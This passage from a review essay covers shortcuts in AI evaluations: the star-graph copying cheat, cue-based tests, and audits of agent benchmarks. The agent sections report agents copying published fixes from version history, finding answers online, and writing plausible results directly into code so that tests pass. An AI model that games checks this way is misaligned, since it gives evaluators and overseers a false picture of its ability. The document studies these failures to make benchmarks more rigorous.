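3. Only node 1 is left to learn from. The rule fails there, because two edges leave node 5. The model would have to discover the whole backward trace from this one node, and a method that gets two of the three steps right does no better than a guess.
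4. The model memorises the first node for each training graph instead.
5. On a new graph, it has no correct path to look at. It picks a neighbour of the start at random and follows that branch to the end.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that took its answers from the questioner. The rule works only when the model is given the correct path so far, as it is during training, whereas the shortcuts in travel and block tasks need only the task description. Training therefore looks successful, but the model has to guess when it must produce the path itself.

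The researchers trained two transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs. All three learned the training graphs perfectly but scored only about 1/k on new graphs of the same shape. To confirm the cause, they gave each model a random neighbour of the start as the first node. The models followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the target.

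The cheat can inflate a score if a benchmark grades each step separately and supplies the correct earlier steps. With m steps per branch, a model that uses the cheat gets m − 1 of them right and guesses the other, so its expected score is

1 − (1 − 1/k) / m.

This is 83% for the example graph and 95% for two branches of ten steps. In both cases, the model finds the whole path only half the time.

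Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried removing the cheat. When they trained models to write the path from the target back to the start, even models trained from scratch solved the task. Each step is still a single look-up, as in the cheat, but in this order the look-ups are the right method. In another version, they kept the usual order and replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless tokens. Most models then couldn't even fit the training graphs, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task. Ordinary training therefore failed even though the networks could represent a solution.

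Later experiments have reproduced the result. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), ordinary next-token models stayed at about 20% on graphs with five branches, which is chance. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that next-token training stayed at 50% on two-branch graphs however much data they used. Training the model to predict one additional token at each point raised this to 100% with 500,000 training graphs. At the start node, this model has to predict the next two nodes of the path, and it can't find the second by looking up one edge.

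Huang and colleagues then replaced the star with a binary tree, in which the path forks at every node before the last. The previous node no longer determines the next one, so the cheat fails. Models trained on next-token prediction now did better with more data and larger sizes. Training models to predict additional tokens still worked better in most settings, so its advantage does not come only from blocking the cheat.

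### Too much help in training

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the main problem is the lack of training on smaller parts of the task, not the cheat itself. A model that can already trace two edges back has only one more step to learn before it can trace three. But in the standard star-graph task, every example requires the full trace, and the nodes that could have taught shorter traces teach only the copying rule.

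Frydenlund first confirmed that models still failed with a fresh supply of graphs throughout training, even on graphs of only nine nodes. Several small changes then made the task learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the answer, so that the model has to bridge several edges;
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path, nearest first, above every other node;
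- training on trees whose branches fork, and testing on stars;
- choosing targets from anywhere along a branch instead of only its end;
- mixing branches of different lengths.

The last two leave the cheat fully available, since the model still sees the correct path so far and can copy the next node. They helped anyway, which is good evidence that blocking the cheat is not essential.

In another test, models had to list the first node of every branch paired with that branch's last node. This only requires following each branch, not choosing between them, yet models learned the task in just 4 of 80 training runs. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a branch from shuffled edges, not planning. Putting each branch's edges in order, while still mixing the branches together, also made some graphs learnable.

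Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same failure would affect more complex tasks, such as writing a story whose ending depends on an earlier decision about the backstory. Frydenlund calls this unfounded or at least extremely limited, because such minor changes fix the failure. That seems right for the star graph. But none of the fixes worked reliably on larger graphs, so the experiments do not show that ordinary training is enough for long searches.

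### Cues in the graph itself

The shape of the graph can also reveal the answer to a path-finding task. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained small models on tasks made of statements such as "A is B", each representing an edge. The question names a starting node and two candidates, and the model has to decide which candidate the edges lead to. They adapted their task generator from an earlier benchmark and tried to remove superficial cues, but correct candidates still tended to have fewer incoming edges than wrong ones.

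The test for this cue used pairs of graphs that differed only in the direction of one or two irrelevant edges. The correct answer and the path to it stayed the same, but the correct candidate had fewer incoming edges in one graph and more in the other. Models that answered directly did much worse when the cue pointed to the wrong candidate. A model trained to write out its reasoning was barely affected by this change, but it had learned a similar cue about the nodes next to the start, which affected both its first step and its final answer.

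All these models did well on new tasks with three to six steps, like those in training. On tasks with seven to twelve steps, the one that wrote out its reasoning did worst. Two models that instead fed their internal states back into themselves before answering were much less sensitive to either cue and kept the highest accuracy on the longer tasks.

### A task designed to exclude shortcuts

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, use star graphs to measure how many steps a model can look ahead without writing anything down. Several features of the design close off other ways to score:

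- All the branches have the same length and shape, so neither length nor the number of edges at a node gives the answer away.
- The model names only the first node after the start. With no later nodes to predict, it has nothing to copy.
- Branches have at least three steps. In a two-step branch, the node next to the target is also the node next to the start, so a model could simply copy the target's neighbour.
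- Node labels and the order of the edges are random, and no test graph appears in the training set.
- Each model trains on branches of one length, so it cannot build up from shorter ones.

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across graphs, because guessing pays better when there are fewer branches. Xu and colleagues therefore convert it into a chance-corrected skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

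Skill is 0 for random guessing among the branches and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

A model gets credit for a given number of steps only if guessing would do as well less than once in 100,000 tests. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, this takes 26 correct answers, while guessing would give about 10. Each number of steps is tested with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and the model needs to pass only one of these five tests. A guesser would therefore get credit at most five times in 100,000.

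| Model | How it learned the task | Test graphs per setting | Most steps above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 2,048 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 2,048 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 2,048 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 2,048 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 2,048 | 5 |
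| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 100 | 7 |

The small transformer solved three-step graphs perfectly with up to five branches but performed at chance on four-step graphs. This fits the earlier failures, since Frydenlund's smallest graphs and the two-branch graphs of Huang and colleagues had four steps. It also supports Frydenlund's diagnosis, because the model could not learn the backward trace from the first node alone, even though the cheat was impossible without later nodes to copy.

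The limits in the table are less sharp than they look. At five steps, GPT-4o had a skill of at least 0.96 with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but was at chance with 4, while Qwen3-32B succeeded only with 4 and 5 branches. Four branches should not be harder than ten, so luck in training probably plays a part, and repeated runs might exceed these limits.

The strict threshold can also hide a weak ability. Without examples, GPT-5.4 did better than chance on six-step graphs at every number of branches, though it didn't pass the test on any single set of 100 graphs. It got about 207 answers right across the five sets, where guessing would give about 138. The gap is over seven standard deviations, so GPT-5.4 could evidently do some six-step look-ahead without examples.

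Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained on five steps beat chance on graphs with up to eight. Failing to learn the longer tasks therefore did not mean that models were unable to do them. Xu and colleagues also examined models' wrong answers on branches longer than those in training. For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% of these answers were nodes on the correct branch, further along than the first. The model had started tracing backwards from the target and stopped too early. The scorer counts this as an error even though the model has identified the right branch, and skill can even fall below zero.

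When Xu and colleagues instead trained the models to write out the backward path, all the Qwen models solved 20-step graphs, the longest they tested, after about 20 training updates. The task is therefore easy once a model has learned the method and can write out the steps. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Abulhair Saparov and others, in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead without writing out the steps, because their training included short problems as well as long ones.

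GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models can probably go further. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher scores for GPT-6 Astra on tasks that need successive steps without written reasoning. These tasks include following chains of look-ups, which a model must also do to trace a branch backwards. Nobody seems to have published star-graph results for GPT-6 Astra.

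Another test of GPT-6 Astra shows why equal branches are useful. The blog post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes LatentMathBench, which asks for the result of a long chain of small calculations with no written working. GPT-6 Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could. The benchmark's author then noticed that on some long but simple chains, GPT-6 Astra could use statistical tricks to predict the result without doing every step, because multiplication and division make some results more likely than others. After the author switched to operations that can produce any result, such as addition and swapping two values, every model scored lower and GPT-6 Astra's lead shrank to about three times. The tricks may explain part of the original lead, but most of it remained.

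### Shortcuts in probes

Some researchers look for signs of foresight in a model's internal state instead of in its answers. They train a probe, a small network that uses this state to predict something about what the model will do next. If the probe can predict the length of the model's reasoning from the state at the start, the model may seem to have planned that reasoning.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this on twelve kinds of task, with Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they trained on the tasks. For most tasks, the early internal states were of little use for predicting the length of the reasoning. Two exceptions, Parity and Subsum, looked like evidence of planning. In Parity, the model must determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and in Subsum it must find the last digit of the largest sum that part of a list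 can give.

In both, however, the model works through the input item by item, so a longer input leads to longer reasoning. The probe could therefore predict the length of the reasoning from the length of the input, which the model can register without planning anything.

A third task, Cycle, separates the two. The model receives a list of edges that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and must say whether two given nodes are in the same loop. The length of the reasoning depends on the distance between the nodes, not the number of edges in the prompt, and the probe predicted poorly on this task. Another Parity result is consistent with this. A probe for the final answer stayed at about 50% until the smaller model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97%, so the model had evidently not worked out the answer beforehand.

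A probe thus needs the same controls as a benchmark. The simplest would be to predict the length of the reasoning from the length of the input alone, then check whether adding the internal state improves the prediction. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) studies models trained to reason internally and, as a different control, checks whether ordinary models without that training show the same patterns.

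Probes can also miss foresight when a model uses a different method from the one they were designed to detect. *The Depth Ceiling* measured how much of the small transformer's attention went to the edges of the correct branch. On the three-step graphs the model solved, this share was well above 1/k when the number of branches, k, was three or more, as expected if the model traced backwards. With two branches, the share stayed near one half, although the model solved those graphs perfectly. The paper suggests that the model followed one branch forwards and chose the other if the target wasn't there.

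### What star graphs leave out

A star graph has no costs, deadlines or competing goals, and taking a step never changes which later steps are possible, as moving a block does in a block-stacking task. Its node labels are arbitrary, so a model can't use what it knows about cities or warehouses. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis acknowledge that real tasks often contain local cues that would make a solution easier to discover. Frydenlund goes further and warns against using graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search, because its difficulties may be specific to the set-up.

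The backward trace is also a fixed procedure, like the two-stage method for Blocksworld. A perfect score shows that a model can carry out several look-ups, each depending on the last, but not that it can compare plans. Looking seven steps ahead means finding a path of seven edges, which does not necessarily take seven successive operations. A network can join neighbouring edges in pairs, then join the pairs, and so on, covering eight edges in three rounds. Frydenlund proved in 2024 that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the branch length is enough.

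A score above chance has few possible explanations. A model that reliably names the right branch must have connected the start to the target somehow, because nothing else in the graph distinguishes the branches. Researchers can also vary one source of difficulty at a time. The small transformer failed with ten branches because it never learned to name a neighbour of the start reliably. With four steps and fewer branches, it learned to name a neighbour but could not find the right one. On a travel benchmark, both failures would have appeared only as a lower score.

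These limits apply to look-ahead that a model does without writing out intermediate steps. Most planning benchmarks allow written reasoning, which may let a model that can otherwise trace only five edges follow twenty.

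## Agent tasks that pass without the intended work

An agent is a language model with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It has much more to work with than a model answering a star-graph question, which has little except the graph. An agent benchmark gives the agent a task in a software environment, and a program then checks the environment's final state.

In τ-bench, a customer service agent handles a simulated customer's request using a company's rules and a database of bookings or orders. The scorer checks whether the database ends up in the correct state and, on some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain required text (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*). Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the changed program. In *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents write their results, such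 as a corrected X-ray report, to a file, and a separate program compares it with references that the agents cannot see.

Such scorers accept any route to the right result, which is fair to agents that find an unusual solution. But an agent can also pass without doing the intended work, in three different ways:

- The structure of the task makes it easy, so a simple rule gives the right result.
- The answer is available somewhere in the environment, and the agent copies it.
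- The agent tampers with the scorer.

Unlike a simple rule or a copied answer, tampering makes the score itself false. It is a security problem and gives little evidence of how hard the tasks are.

### Doing nothing

An agent that does nothing can pass a task if the correct outcome is to change nothing. In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The scorer often requires no particular text in the reply.

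Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that ended every task immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Another trivial agent, which replied with all the data it had, passed 40% and 9.6%. It scored higher because it also passed some tasks that require text from the database.

An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. The lower score doesn't mean that GPT-4o achieved less, because its passes could all be among the 38% of tasks that accept an empty run, or all among the 62% that don't. Its success rate on the tasks that require action could therefore be anything from 0% to 56%.

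Refusing a forbidden request takes work for an agent that is trying to help, because it has to find the relevant rule and apply it to a customer who wants a different answer. An agent that does this deserves to pass, but the scorer also passes an agent that says nothing. *TREK* avoids this problem by requiring a refusal to give the right reason.

A later test found fewer retail tasks with this weakness. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, gave τ-bench's official scorer an empty run for each of the 115 retail tasks, and 5 passed (4.3%). The earlier figure of 6% would be about seven tasks. Both papers describe a scorer that checks the final database and any required text, but they may have used different versions of the tasks, and changes to two tasks would be enough to explain the gap. The later test did not cover the airline tasks,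 where the earlier figure was 38%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the scorer detects mistakes. They replayed a successful run, which passed again, and then replayed it with either one wrong database entry or a wrong answer. Both altered runs failed. The scorer therefore seems to work well when a task requires the agent to do something, and the weakness is in the tasks that require no action.

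Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. When a question had no valid answer, the language model judging the replies accepted an empty reply. Running a trivial agent is an easy way to find such problems, but of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA had published results for a comparable baseline, which was a search engine.

### Work done by the surrounding software

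An agent can also pass a task because software other than the language model does the work. Every agent runs inside a harness, a program that connects the model to its tools and often makes some decisions itself.

Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The task is to download trade records page by page from an unreliable service, retry after errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest. In the original version, the harness did all of this. A Kimi model and a Claude model each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

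Another fault was that the scorer checked the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work but never compared the records with the true ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

To separate the two faults, the researchers ran seven models on a task with duplicate records, with and without the harness's help, and scored every run both ways. With the harness doing the work, all seven models submitted identical data, so they tied under either scorer. The results differed once the models had to do the work themselves:

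| Model | Original scorer | Comparison with the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

The original scorer gave Llama more than half the marks for submissions with no correct records. It also ranked GPT-5 well below Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both submitted perfect data.

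However, Llama's score of zero may reflect a failure to write out the records rather than bad decisions. In a related test where the harness handled the mechanical steps, Llama collected about 83% of the records. Without that help, it still fetched records but submitted none.

The harness also affects scores in τ-bench. GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 retail tasks with one of the official harnesses and 6 with another. Some of this difference may be chance, because repeating an unchanged test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its score by two tasks.

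### Reading the logs

The final state rarely shows how an agent reached it, but a log of its actions often does. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks and kept all the logs. They searched some of the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviour matching a written description. One description covered shortcuts and gaming, such as looking for the benchmark's answers online. They then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

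The main search covered 1,634 logs from three benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, agents found the official answer in eight cases, either in an online copy of the dataset or in a paper. Some other agents guessed from common patterns instead of doing the required search, which could raise their accuracy. Removing the published answers would stop the copying, but guessing would still work until someone changed the questions.

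In two other benchmarks, agents must reproduce published research (CORE-Bench) or program scientific algorithms (SciCode). Some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests instead of computing them. The tests fail to detect that the work is incomplete, which is a different problem from an easy task or a copied answer.

Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that one of τ-bench's official harnesses was faulty. It shows the model some solved examples, which included tasks from the benchmark itself. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

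There were at least eight cases, because checking flagged logs by hand shows how often the tool raises a false alarm but not how many shortcuts it misses. Reading logs can also show that a score is too low. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

### An agent that found the published fix

Many coding benchmarks use problems that programmers on open-source projects have already solved. The solution may still be online or in the version history that comes with the project's code.

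*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 had to add a function to Ansible, a program for managing computers. It searched the version history and found the change in which Ansible's programmers had added the function. Its solution, based on that change, passed the tests.

Looking for an existing fix is good programming practice, and an employer would be glad to have the working code. But the benchmark uses old problems to predict how agents will handle new ones, and a copied fix doesn't help with that prediction because new problems have no existing fix to find.

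Luo and colleagues call it an unearned pass when an agent gets full marks without showing the intended ability. To find out how common such passes are, they examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They first used a program to search for signs such as the use of version history or outside websites. They then used a language model to read every run and classify the pass as legitimate or not, and another model to challenge that classification. A further check resolved disagreements between the two models.

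The researchers counted an unearned pass as a violation only if the log showed a specific workaround, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection between the workaround and the score. Some unearned passes did not meet this standard. In one, an agent claimed that a web page confirmed its answer, although it had retrieved only the page's introduction. The scorer accepted the answer, but nothing showed that the agent was exploiting a known weakness.

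Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. This comparison excludes the eight runs on which they disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

On SWE-bench Pro, the violation rates varied enormously between models:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
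| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

A task counts if any of the model's passing attempts involved a violation, so the share of individual runs with violations could be lower. The rates were also much lower on some other benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of the tasks compared.

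Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the newest models in the table are more honest. Most of the fall came from agents using version history less, and the test set-ups did not all give agents the same access to it or to the internet, so some agents may have been unable to reach a fix to copy.

Differences in which tasks the models passed explain at most part of the fall. Fable 5 passed 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 did not, and it had violations on 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24, or 67%, still far above Fable 5.1's 11%.

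Other audits of coding tasks give very different figures. Luo and colleagues cite an audit of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. It found that the agent looked up the published solution in 57% of runs and searched the version history in 9%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly used the same model and found problems in only 14 of 130 SWE-bench Pro runs (11%), even though those runs were selected because they looked suspicious. The audits differ in what they count and in what the agents could reach, so there is no single rate for a model or a benchmark.

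### How common the problem is

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. They checked each run for a weakness in the set-up (such as an answer the agent could access), evidence that the agent had used it, and a score that depended on it. An invalid submission that received full marks counted even if the agent had not exploited the weakness deliberately, but opening a hidden file without using it did not.

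The highest rates, 67.0% on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and 66.7% on AutoLab, are not typical. The Frontier Science figure covers only passing runs, in which the agents had mostly found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Five other sets consisted of runs chosen because they looked suspicious. In the remaining nine sets, 21 of 1,377 runs (1.5%) had a problem, and five of these sets had none. The problem therefore seems to be concentrated in benchmarks whose answers are easy to find.

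The Frontier Science figure may still be too low. In a check of 53 hand-labelled runs, the automated audit missed 9 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a solution and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. In the other three, the model used no tools and seemed to have remembered the answer. An audit of an agent's actions will miss such cases.

### Scores after correction

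To measure how much a weakness adds to a score, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without it from the score with it:

G = S_exploit − S_intended.

In the five cases with suitable scores, the gap G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap came from WildClawBench, whose scorer gave full marks to an empty submission. The same submission scored zero once the scorer checked that it was valid.

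In another case, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which others, and the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. The researchers built this example themselves, so it shows how much such a pattern can raise a score, but not how often agents use one.

On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, a gap of 0.447. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how persistently the agents searched, so the gap may not be due only to removing access to the answer, although Shao and colleagues present it as that effect. The five cases are not a random sample, so their gaps don't show how much benchmark scores are inflated on average.

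Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and ran agents on them again. In one, the agent had to build a computer model of an industrial robot from files describing its parts. Three models originally passed by downloading a published description. With internet access blocked, each model had three new attempts, and only Claude Fable 5 passed, once. Most of the original success on this task depended on the download.

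Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the Ansible task, where it wrote a working solution after the researchers removed the published fix from the version history. The model had therefore been able to do the task all along, even though it had not earned its original pass.

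## Detecting a shortcut

Luo and colleagues saw in the run logs that the agent had copied a published fix, so they could remove the fix and test again. A model that groups cities by region doesn't copy anything, so researchers need other tests to detect that it is using this rule. The table lists five kinds of test, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
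|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut baseline | A suspected rule, written as a program | The share of tasks the rule solves | Whether a model uses the rule |
| Partial-input baseline | Tasks with an essential part removed | How much the remaining part gives away | Cues that depend on the whole task |
| Conflict instances | Tasks on which the rule gives a wrong answer | The drop in a model's score | The cause of the drop, if the tasks are also harder in other ways |
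| Irrelevant changes | The same tasks, reordered or reworded | How much the score depends on presentation | Rules that ignore presentation |
| Reasoning and internal states | Written reasoning or recorded network activity | Signs of the rule at work | Whether those signs determine the answer |

Much of the evidence about these tests comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The answer is a single word, so some of the tests must be adapted for plans.

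### Writing the rule as a program

Earlier examples of shortcut baselines include the nine-city grouping program, the calendar search that takes the first free slot, and the τ-bench agent that does nothing. Such a program needs very little compute, and the benchmark's own validator can score it. The results show both the share of tasks the rule solves and which tasks they are, and that list is useful for later tests.

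Some rules give an answer on only a few tasks. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied the rule that a premise implies any hypothesis made up entirely of the premise's words. In the training data of MultiNLI, a large inference dataset, they found 2,158 examples that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it. The rule is right 89% of the time when it applies, but it applies to only 0.6% of the 392,702 examples. On similar data, the strict rule could account for very little of a high score, though a looser version ("the more shared words, the likelier an entailment") would apply to more examples. A benchmark author should report both how often a rule applies and how often it is right when it does.

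Equal scores don't show that a model uses the rule. Suppose the program and the model each solve 80 of 100 tasks. If their successes were independent, we would expect both to solve about 64 of the same tasks, so an overlap of 78 would be suspicious. But two unrelated methods can also overlap heavily because some tasks are easy for both.

### Hiding part of the task

If a model beats guessing when it sees too little of a task to solve it properly, the part it sees contains a cue to the answer. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak et al. (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses of ten inference datasets without the premises. On six of them, it did better than always giving the most common answer. On SNLI, the most popular dataset at the time, it scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common answer. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published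 result for systems that read both the premise and the hypothesis.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI with a simpler classifier. They traced the cues to how paid workers had written the examples. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. For a contradiction, they often added a word such as "no" or "nobody". For an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the original photographs showed dogs.

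These results are old, but the same kind of problem appears in tasks that language models write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4.

A benchmark's text can contain cues to the correct answers even when a program computes them all. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks in which an assistant reads a company policy and a customer's request, then chooses one of seven actions, such as answering, calling a tool or refusing. A program derived the correct action from hidden facts, and language models wrote the text without seeing that action. In the tasks that varied the customer's dialect, a simple classifier that saw only the request chose correctly 73.3% of the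 time, above the study's limit of 41.7%. After other language models rewrote the scenarios, either the policy or the request alone was enough to get every dialect task right. A weaker cue, in tasks with missing information, disappeared after the rewriting.

The cues also affected the study's main result. Letting the assistant reason before it chose raised its score by 17.3 percentage points on all 300 tasks, but by 20.8 points on the 240 tasks outside the two groups with cues. The likely reason is that an assistant can use such cues without reasoning, so reasoning raises its score less on tasks that contain them.

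A researcher could remove the dates and event constraints from NATURAL PLAN's trips but keep the list of flights. If a model still often found the reference itinerary, the order of cities within the flight pairs would be a likely cue. The trips have no most common answer to serve as a baseline, so the researcher should compare the model with a program that guesses among the itineraries the listed flights allow.

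A benchmark can contain shortcuts even when partial-input baselines score low on it. The word-overlap rule, for example, needs both sentences, so a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect it. A small gap between partial-input and full-input scores is also ambiguous. On the two hardest rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a model trained on both sentences scored 43.3% and 43.0%, while one trained only on hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5%. The paper's explanation is that the examples were too hard for the model trained on both sentences to make use of the premise.

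### Tasks on which the rule fails

McCoy and colleagues tested the word-overlap rule with a set of conflict instances called HANS. They targeted three versions of the rule, which assume that a premise implies

- any hypothesis made up of its words (lexical overlap);
- any unbroken stretch of its words (subsequence);
- any complete clause or phrase inside it (constituent).

"The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. For each of the three versions of the rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the rule is right and five where it is wrong. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd.

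BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MultiNLI after training on it. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, it nearly always gave the answer the rule predicts, even when that answer was wrong. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested newer models on a sample of HANS in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* The HANS columns give scores for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent examples, in that order.

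| Model | Ordinary examples | HANS, rule right | HANS, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | 84% | 95%, 99%, 98% | 16%, 4%, 16% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 99.0%, 99.7%, 95.9% | 42.2%, 6.0%, 0.8% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, with solved examples | 35.6% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 96.7%, 95.8%, 96.7% | 100%, 73.5%, 80.0% |

ChatGLM3-6B's HANS scores are consistent with following the rule perfectly, but also with answering "entailment" to everything. Its 35.6% on ordinary examples, where guessing gives about 33%, suggests that it was doing something close to the latter. BERT scored 84% on ordinary examples, so it was not doing this. Interpreting scores on conflict instances therefore also requires scores on ordinary tasks.

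GPT-4's score on HANS depends on the prompt. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) found that an early version of GPT-4 got only 46–48% of the subsequence examples and 35–49% of the constituent examples right when the rule gave the wrong answer. Nobody seems to have published HANS scores for the strongest models of 2025 or 2026.

A newer test of the same kind uses syllogisms, short arguments whose conclusions can be valid but hard to believe, or invalid but believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scores every answer twice, once against logic and once against believability. Six models scored above 95% on logic. Answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, matched believability 14.5 points more often than they matched logic. This method would also work well for planning, since a researcher can check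 each plan against both the rules of the task and the plan the shortcut would produce.

A model can fail a conflict instance even when it has the ability to solve it. BERT scored 0% on examples that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", although earlier work had found that it could tell subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's HANS scores rose to almost 100%. BERT could already represent the distinction but had not learned to use it for inference.

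### What an 83-point gap shows

Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 trips on which grouping by region works and 12 of 100 on which it fails. The difference is 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83, or 83 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.039,

so the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.83 ± 1.96 × 0.039, or about 75 to 91 points. Newcombe's method, which works better for proportions near 0 or 1, gives 73 to 89 points. Either way, chance in the choice of tasks cannot explain the gap, provided that the tasks are independent of one another. If all 200 trips used the same few maps, the true uncertainty would be larger.

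The interval doesn't show what causes the gap. A model that uses no shortcut and gets each step of a plan right 99% of the time would complete 95% of five-step plans (0.99⁵) but only 12% of 211-step plans (0.99²¹¹). If the trips on which grouping fails were that much longer, length alone would produce the whole gap. More realistic differences in length would also affect scores, since the same model would complete only 82% of 20-step plans.

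The same problem affects a well-known result from Gururangan and colleagues. They split the SNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. They attribute most of the models' success to cues in the hypotheses. But the two sets may also differ in vocabulary, length or ambiguity, so some of the 20.7-point gap may have other causes.

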